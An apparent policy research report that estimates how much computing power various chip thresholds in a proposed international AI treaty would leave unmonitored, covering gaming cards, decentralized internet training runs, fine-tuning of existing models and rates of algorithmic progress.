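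Chip makers' disclosures give a rough idea of the error in these estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips, then cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. This correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents from the estimated world total, almost as much computing power as all the chips in the list above combined.

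The database leaves out most of Nvidia's smaller and older data-center chips, such as the T4, V100 and A10. TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped a total of about 6.4 million data-center GPUs in 2022 and 2023, while Epoch AI counts only about 2.1 million A100s, H100s and their Chinese versions in those years. If the other 4.3 million had TPPs between 1,000 and 2,000, they would add 0.27 to 0.55 million H100-equivalents. Including sales from before 2022 would raise that figure, though some of the chips will have failed. Half a million H100-equivalents is a reasonable middle estimate.

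### Gaming cards, consoles and Macs

Consumer sales figures are less precise. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics industry, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024, and in most recent years the total has been between 30 and 50 million. Laptops contain millions more graphics chips. Nvidia's revenue gives a rough check. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had record quarterly gaming revenue of $4.3 billion. At an average of $300 per chip, that would be about 14 million chips, including those in laptops.

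Between 100 and 300 million of these graphics cards are probably still in use. The lower figure is close to the number of people who use Steam each month, and the higher one allows for people who don't play games on Steam and for cards in offices and cafés. The estimate below assumes 200 million cards, most of them slow, since cheap and mid-range cards dominate Valve's survey of Steam users. If the average card were as fast as an RTX 4060, together they would equal 12.2 million H100s.

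Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018, but market researchers estimate that it ships more than 20 million Macs a year. About 100 million Macs with Apple's own chips are probably in use, and a typical one has a TPP of about 300.

The table combines these estimates.

| Hardware | Working units | Typical TPP | Millions of H100-equivalents | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center chips, TPP 4,800 or more | Over 10 million | 4,992 and up | 19.1 | Not estimated |
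| TPU v4, TPU v5e, Trainium1 and similar | 3.6 million | 3,000–4,400 | 0.7 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 million | 2,368 | 0.2 | 0.15–0.34 |
| Older and smaller Nvidia data-center chips | About 5 million | 1,000–2,000 | 0.5 | 0.15–0.7 |
| RTX 4090 and 5090 | 1.5 million | 5,285–6,704 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Gaming cards, TPP 1,600 to 4,800 | 30 million | 2,300 | 4.4 | 2.2–6.5 |
| Gaming cards, TPP 967 to 1,600 | 50 million | 1,250 | 3.9 | 2.0–5.9 |
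| Slower gaming cards | 120 million | 400 | 3.0 | 1.5–4.5 |
| PlayStation 5 | 90 million | 329 | 1.9 | 1.5–1.9 |
| Macs with Apple chips | 100 million | 300 | 1.9 | 1.3–2.5 |

These add up to about 36 million H100-equivalents, and consumer machines account for more than two-fifths of that. The total leaves out phones and ordinary office PCs. Apple said in 2021 that more than a billion iPhones were in use. At an average TPP of 200, a billion iPhones would add 12.6 million H100-equivalents, more than all the gaming cards in the table. Including phones would make the remainder look much larger, but no proposed line covers them, and they are the hardest of these machines to use for AI training.

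### What each line leaves out

The next table applies five possible lines to these estimates. The fourth is a flat limit for any kind of chip, set at the TPP of the RTX 4060, a popular mid-range card. The fifth is the MIRI draft's rule for groups of more than sixteen H100-equivalents. The middle columns are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Line | Left out in data centers | Left out in consumer machines | Total left out | Share of 36 million |
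|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 1.4 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 46% |
| All of 3A090, with the consumer exclusion | 0.7 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 44% |
| All of 3A090, without the exclusion | 0.7 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 32% |
| TPP of 967 or more (RTX 4060) | Almost none | 6.8 | 6.8 | 19% |
| Only groups above 16 H100-equivalents | 0.2–1.0 | 15.6 | 15.8–16.7 | 44–46% |

The margins of error are large. Under the 4,800 line, the total could plausibly be from 9 to 23 million, or from about a third of the world's computing power to just over half. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number and speed of gaming cards. This uncertainty does not affect the order of the first four lines, because each covers everything the previous one covers, apart from a few unusual chips with low performance density.

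A limit of 4,800 leaves out 1.4 million H100-equivalents of data-center hardware. All Chinese companies together had about 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures cited in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million. The limit would leave all of Google's TPU v5es outside the ban. These chips are already installed in Google's data centers and amount to about 468,000 H100-equivalents, some 29,000 times the MIRI limit.

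Covering all of 3A090 brings in the older Google and Amazon chips, but the published thresholds still leave out the H20. Dropping the consumer exclusion brings in another 4.4 million H100-equivalents, although a few fast cards would still not be covered. Nvidia's RTX 3080, for example, has a TPP of about 1,900, but its 628-square-millimetre die gives it a density of only 3.0, which is too low to be covered.

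The MIRI rule leaves out about as much computing power as the 4,800 line, because almost every home is below the limit. The figure for data centers is a guess that assumes 1% to 5% of their capacity is in groups of sixteen H100-equivalents or fewer. But under the MIRI rule nobody can lawfully keep more than sixteen H100-equivalents of unmonitored AI chips in one place, whereas a limit on single chips lets one owner keep a hundred thousand uncovered processors in a building. This advantage would disappear if gaming cards did not count as AI chips.

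These figures leave out covered chips that inspectors fail to find. The MIRI team estimates that up to a million H100s have reached China illegally. A million H100s would have more computing power than all the uncovered chips in Epoch AI's database combined.

### Does the amount matter, or the share?

Scher and colleagues want governments to find old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of all chips.

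The amount of computing power a line leaves out can grow even as its share of the total falls. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of data-center computing power tripled in 2025, and companies' spending plans suggest similar growth in 2026. If so, the stock would reach 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Consumer hardware grows much more slowly. Gaming chips sold at the record quarterly rate would add about 4.5 million H100-equivalents a year, before subtracting discarded cards. The remainder under a 4,800 line might therefore rise from 16.5 million to about 20 million, while its share of the total fell from 46% to about a quarter. Someone tracking only the share would think the treaty had become safer, even though the amount of uncovered hardware had grown.

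The MIRI team's argument is strong for training, because a training run needs a certain number of operations regardless of how many chips other people own. At the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4, OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of what the industry had sold by the end of 2025. A run of 10^25 FLOP in three months needs roughly 1,300 H100s, less than 0.01% of that total. A treaty that monitored 99% of data-center capacity would still leave out 200,000 H100-equivalents.

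The share matters more when developers are racing. An AI company with 1% of the world's computing power would struggle against one with 15%, which can train larger models and run many more experiments. The share could also matter under a ban, because governments that hold nearly all the chips could run existing AI systems to defend their computer networks against whatever a small secret project produced. This would help a great deal if the project had built only a somewhat better hacking tool. If it had built a superintelligence, the MIRI team would expect the defenders to lose, and the ban itself would have kept them from training anything comparable. People who expect AI to advance gradually, with many systems of similar ability, therefore have more reason to care about the share.

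Even where the share matters to a treaty, it often matters because it determines the amount. Suppose inspectors can keep a register of chips accurate to within 1%. They could lose track of 200,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 20 million, but 600,000 in a world with 60 million. To keep the risk constant, inspectors would have to become more accurate as the industry grows.

The absolute amount is also an incomplete measure, because it ranks 1.9 million H100-equivalents in 90 million homes as more dangerous than 1.4 million in a few thousand data centers. Data centers have fast networks, technicians and often a single owner who can use all the hardware for one project. How far anyone could pool the machines in people's homes is a separate question, but uncovered chips in homes and data centers should not be added together as though they carried the same risk. A treaty would do better to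 set one limit for uncovered chips in data centers and judge the rest by how easily someone could gather them.

### Why lowering the line does not remove the remainder

Among the processors discussed so far with TPPs between 1,865 and 6,704, no chip is more than a fifth faster than the next one down, so any limit in that range separates chips of similar speed. Lowering the line from 4,800 to 4,000 would cover the RTX 4090 D but leave the RTX 5080 just outside. Any lower line would also leave out chips just below it, until it covered almost everything.

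A lower line leaves out less computing power, but each step down covers more chips than the last, because cheap chips sell in much larger numbers than expensive ones. There are about 80 slow gaming cards for every RTX 4090 or 5090, and together the slow cards have more than five times as much computing power. The table shows what each step down would add.

| Change | Extra machines covered | H100-equivalents covered | Machines per H100-equivalent | Main owners |
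|---|---|---|---|---|
| From TPP 4,800 to all of 3A090, with the exclusion | 3.6 million | 0.7 million | 5 | Google and Amazon |
| Drop the consumer exclusion | 30 million | 4.4 million | 7 | Households, schools and studios |
| Lower the line to the RTX 4060 | About 56 million | 4.7 million | 12 | Households and small cloud companies |
| Cover every gaming card, PlayStation 5 and Mac | 310 million | 6.8 million | 46 | Households |

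The first step adds little work for inspectors, because two companies own nearly all the extra chips and inspectors would be visiting their data centers anyway. It also halves the uncovered hardware in data centers. The next step covers six times as much computing power, but it reaches about 30 million machines, most of them in private homes. It would also cover the PlayStation 5 Pro, which adds another 4.5 million machines if one in twenty of the consoles Sony has sold is a Pro. By the last step, inspectors would have to register 46 machines to account for the equivalent of one H100.

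Manufacturers also respond to the line by designing chips just below it. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about 237,000 A800s and H800s in roughly a year under the first version of 3A090, together equivalent to 155,000 H100s. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap, Nvidia sold 1.5 million H20s, worth about $18 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $12,000 each. Together, the H20s have the arithmetic speed of 224,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.8 million. The estimates in this ladder use TPP, so they greatly understate how useful the H20s are for running large models.

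Lowering the line would not stop manufacturers from designing chips just under it, but it would make each of those chips less useful. A buyer who wanted the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would need at least 3,300 chips just under a limit of 4,800, 9,900 under a limit of 1,600, or 16,400 under a limit of 967. The larger clusters would cost more and be easier to find. But a lower line would mostly burden people with ordinary gaming cards, who have no part in the manufacturers' decisions. Counting groups of chips addresses the problem more directly, because slower chips don't help a buyer who has to add up the performance of all of them.

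Consumer chips also get faster while a fixed line stays where it is. Nvidia's RTX 3060, which cost $329 in 2021, has a TPP of 815. The RTX 5060, which cost $299 in 2025, has a TPP of about 1,230, roughly 50% more. If people kept the same number of cards but upgraded to faster ones at that rate, the computing power left uncovered would grow by about 10% a year.

At the same rate, Nvidia's $300 cards would pass a TPP of 1,600 in about 2028 and 4,800 around 2040. Each time a popular model crossed the line, millions of new owners would come under the ban, and governments would face demands to raise the limit, as American officials did in the 1990s. Raising it would exempt those cards again, along with any data-center chips of the same speed. A lower line makes this problem worse because ordinary cards reach it sooner.

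## What could be trained on the hardware left out?

Uncovered hardware is most dangerous when one owner can use it for a single training run. A TPP limit of 4,800 would leave out Google's TPU v5e accelerators, which together have the computing power of 468,000 H100s. At half their rated 16-bit speed, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over an hour and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs of 2025, in 25 days. Google would have to link several data centers to do this, but it owns them all. The consumer machines left out by the same limit have about 30 times as much computing power, but they belong to hundreds of millions of people.

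### How long a run would take

The MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s rests partly on this calculation:

time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed used)

Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit speed perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and one of 10^24 FLOP takes two years. A developer can't reduce the official size of a run by using 8-bit numbers, because the draft counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

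The table repeats the calculation for gaming cards. The middle column shows the draft's limit on further training of existing models.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 at home | 0.33 | 350 days | 9.6 years | 96 years |
| A room of 40 RTX 4090s | 13.3 | 8.8 days | 88 days | 2.4 years |
| A room of 40 RTX 5090s | 16.9 | 6.9 days | 69 days | 1.9 years |
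| Sixteen H100s | 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2.0 years |

The room of RTX 4090s would stay below the draft's limit, while the room of RTX 5090s would be just above it. These times assume that:

- the developer uses 8-bit numbers throughout
- the chips reach half their rated speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic
- the machines run day and night without failing, and the owner never replaces them with faster ones
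- the model fits in memory, and the chips never wait for data from each other

The last assumption is the weakest. As a rule of thumb, developers train a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter, and each token takes about six operations per parameter. A run of 10^22 FLOP therefore suits a model with about 9 billion parameters, and a run of 10^24 suits one with about 91 billion. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the smaller model needs about 146 GB, six times what an RTX 4090 has. The larger one needs about 1,460 GB, more than forty RTX 4090s or sixteen H100s have in total. Developers can reduce memory use, but this usually slows training. The owner of a single card would probably train a smaller model on more text, which gives a weaker result for the same FLOP.

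A hobbyist could still reach 10^22 FLOP by running an RTX 4090 for 350 days, which would use about $380 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. But nobody would do this by mistake, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives that as one reason for setting the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP.

### Why pooled machines are slower than their ratings suggest

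Forty cards in forty homes would have to exchange data over the internet, which is slower than the local network they could share in one room. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over such connections would take about eight days per update and 5,000 years in total.

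Home computers also have too little memory to hold a large model, and their owners switch them off. Ordinary training software stops when one machine goes offline, and the developer has to restart from the last saved copy. If the graphics cards differ in speed, the fast ones wait for the slowest.

In *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe a system that reduces all of these problems. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for training models over the internet. They divided a model's layers into seven stages and gave each computer only one stage, so no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Computers with the same stage trained independently and averaged a small part of their parameters in the background, so a slow connection did not hold up the others. The system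 sent more work to faster machines and skipped those that had left.

Pluralis tested this with Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained it on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The result was close to that of a comparison run in a data center. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twice the level at which monitoring begins under the MIRI draft.

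Avraham and colleagues report that the system processed about 170,000 tokens per second, with 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data center. Their figures imply that the pool was rated at about 40 quadrillion FLOP/s in total, equal to roughly 41 H100s if they rated the cards on 16-bit numbers. On that basis, the run used about 22% of the pool's rated speed, whereas the MIRI calculation assumes the equivalent of 100% of 16-bit speed. At the efficiency of Pluralis-8B, forty RTX 4090s in different homes would take about 40 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 11 years to reach 10^24.

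This efficiency might not carry over to other runs. Pluralis contributed some of its own machines and ran the service that admitted new ones. In smaller experiments, training still worked when machines differed tenfold in speed, but it got worse when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the averaging. But slow links can matter less for larger models, because as a model's layers get wider, the arithmetic grows with the square of the width, while the data passing between stages grows only in proportion to it.

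### The largest runs over the internet

Most large runs over the internet have instead used methods based on DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each site trains a full copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites. Douillard's team found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data center.

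The table shows the main runs whose developers have published details, with FLOP estimated by the six-operations rule.

| Model and developer | Year | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites, 112 H100s in total |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
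| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open to anyone with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Open to anyone, mostly consumer GPUs |

All four would have needed approval under the MIRI draft, and none would have exceeded its absolute limit. Covenant-72B reached about half of that limit. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe it as the largest run of its kind (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Its participants compressed their changes to the model more than 146-fold before sending them. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B of 2023, which had nearly twice as much training text. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models had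 different training data and methods.

Covenant-72B is weak evidence about consumer hardware. Eight B200s exceed the MIRI limit, so every participant would have owned a covered chip cluster. INTELLECT-1's sites had eight H100s each, which is below the limit, but together they had seven times the limit and would have counted as one cluster. Only Pluralis-8B, the smallest of the four, relied mainly on the kind of machine people have at home.

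Epoch AI expects these runs to keep growing. They have become about 600,000 times larger since 2020, or 20 times a year, while the largest data-center runs have recently grown fivefold a year. In December 2025 the internet runs were still about a thousand times smaller than those for models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI believes that developers can overcome slow connections, and that the harder problem is recruiting enough hardware. It considers two precedents:

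- At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. A network of that size could train a model with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.
- Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for an AI data center capable of runs of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI concludes that internet projects could grow between 30 and 3,000 times in scale but are unlikely to catch up with the leading companies this decade. They could still exceed a ban's limit. A network the size of Folding@home could reach 20 times the limit in the MIRI draft, and Covenant-72B would need only to double in scale to reach the limit. However, past growth came from legal projects that recruited in public, and Covenant AI rewarded participants through a blockchain. A ban would deter most such participants, so the past trend probably overstates how much these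 projects would grow under one.

### Running and adapting existing models

Anyone who obtains the weights of a finished model can avoid most of this work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* includes a comparison of the best models that fit on one consumer graphics card with the best models of any size. According to a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki, an RTX 5090 could run models that matched the leading ones of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

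Phones are further behind. Tunguz, in *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*, claims that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches OpenAI's GPT-4o, released 23 months earlier. Tunguz is an investor, and the comparison uses one short programming test, so it is weak evidence of the models' general ability.

Adapting a model also takes far less computation than training it from scratch. Covenant-72B's developers fine-tuned it into a chatbot using 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% as many as they had trained it on. By the six-operations rule, this took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in under five days. The MIRI draft would not require anyone to report the fine-tuning.

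The draft's limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, is about 3% of the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3. That is enough for small improvements, though no one knows how much a skilled team could achieve with it. Forty RTX 4090s could reach the limit in about three months.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than ordinary training does, because each computer can generate attempts at a task without waiting for the others. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The computers that generated the attempts did about four times as much computation as those that updated the model. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional data center.

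A ban on large training runs therefore cannot contain a model that is already dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft that nobody had trained such a model yet. They judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to do research that would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If that changed, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which the team expects to be more invasive. Developers have since released stronger models, so negotiators would have to test the assumption again.

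### Is sixteen H100s too low?

One reader of the MIRI proposal argued that it restricts small clusters far more than necessary. Sixteen H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would take about 1,980 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the reader saw no reason to forbid much smaller ones. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s. A cluster of that size would need roughly 50 years to match the largest runs, even if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient.

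A member of the MIRI team replied that the agreement prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit 500 times lower than the reader had assumed. With 8-bit numbers, 64 H100s would reach that limit in six months instead of two years. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much training is dangerous, which determines how large a cluster can be permitted.

MIRI accepts that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need. Researchers can predict how well a larger model will guess the next word, but they can't reliably convert that into real-world abilities, and the predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues for braking. Its caution would deprive people of useful systems that might have been safe.

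MIRI also expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and training would become more efficient in that time. At the threefold yearly improvement that the draft assumes, the tenfold margin in the reader's proposal would last about two years. To give the same protection as a limit of sixteen H100s today, the limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three, which is less than two RTX 4090s.

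The draft restricts research into algorithms so that the limit can stay where it is. Some people who want strong controls on AI object that these restrictions would also slow safety research, which benefits from experiments on capable models. Defenders of the proposal reply that its governing body could approve particular experiments.

### How fast is the required computation falling?

Ho and colleagues based the threefold rate on models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only the initial training. Some recent estimates are similar. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of reaching a given score on difficult tests fell about five- to tenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, the team attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to algorithms. The same article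 quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who guessed that the rate was about fourfold.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI combined its index of model abilities with data on training and found that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much faster rate of 16- to 60-fold a year. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the smallest training run so far to reach each of several scores on an index of AI ability. The paper's overall estimate for the following year, which also draws on other evidence, is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

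Critics of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that its results ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold improvement a year, depending on the score chosen. One suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had inflated the average. The author repeated the analysis without them and got a 16-fold to 44-fold improvement a year. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress, but still thought the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests.

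The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's analysis measures how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already demonstrated. They can do this faster than the original developer did, for example by training a small model on the output of a large one. Under a ban, nobody could train a stronger model to copy, so this source of progress would gradually run out. The estimates of about threefold are meant to include only improvements in algorithms, which could continue without new large models.

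The table shows how long it would take, at different rates, before someone could train the equivalent of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model in one year. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier table and ignores improvements in hardware.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Sixteen H100s | One RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 9.8 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 20-fold | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
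| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for a world with a ban, because they assume developers keep catching up at the pace of 2023 to 2025. But even at the threefold rate, a gaming card could match today's largest training runs about ten years from now, and the MIRI team wants an agreement that could last for decades.

Restricting research on algorithms might not stop this trend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data. It also warns that its estimates rest on limited data and questionable statistical assumptions, and that relaxing those assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. The MIRI draft covers the selection and generation of data, but officials would find it hard to tell forbidden work on training data from ordinary collecting and editing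 of text.
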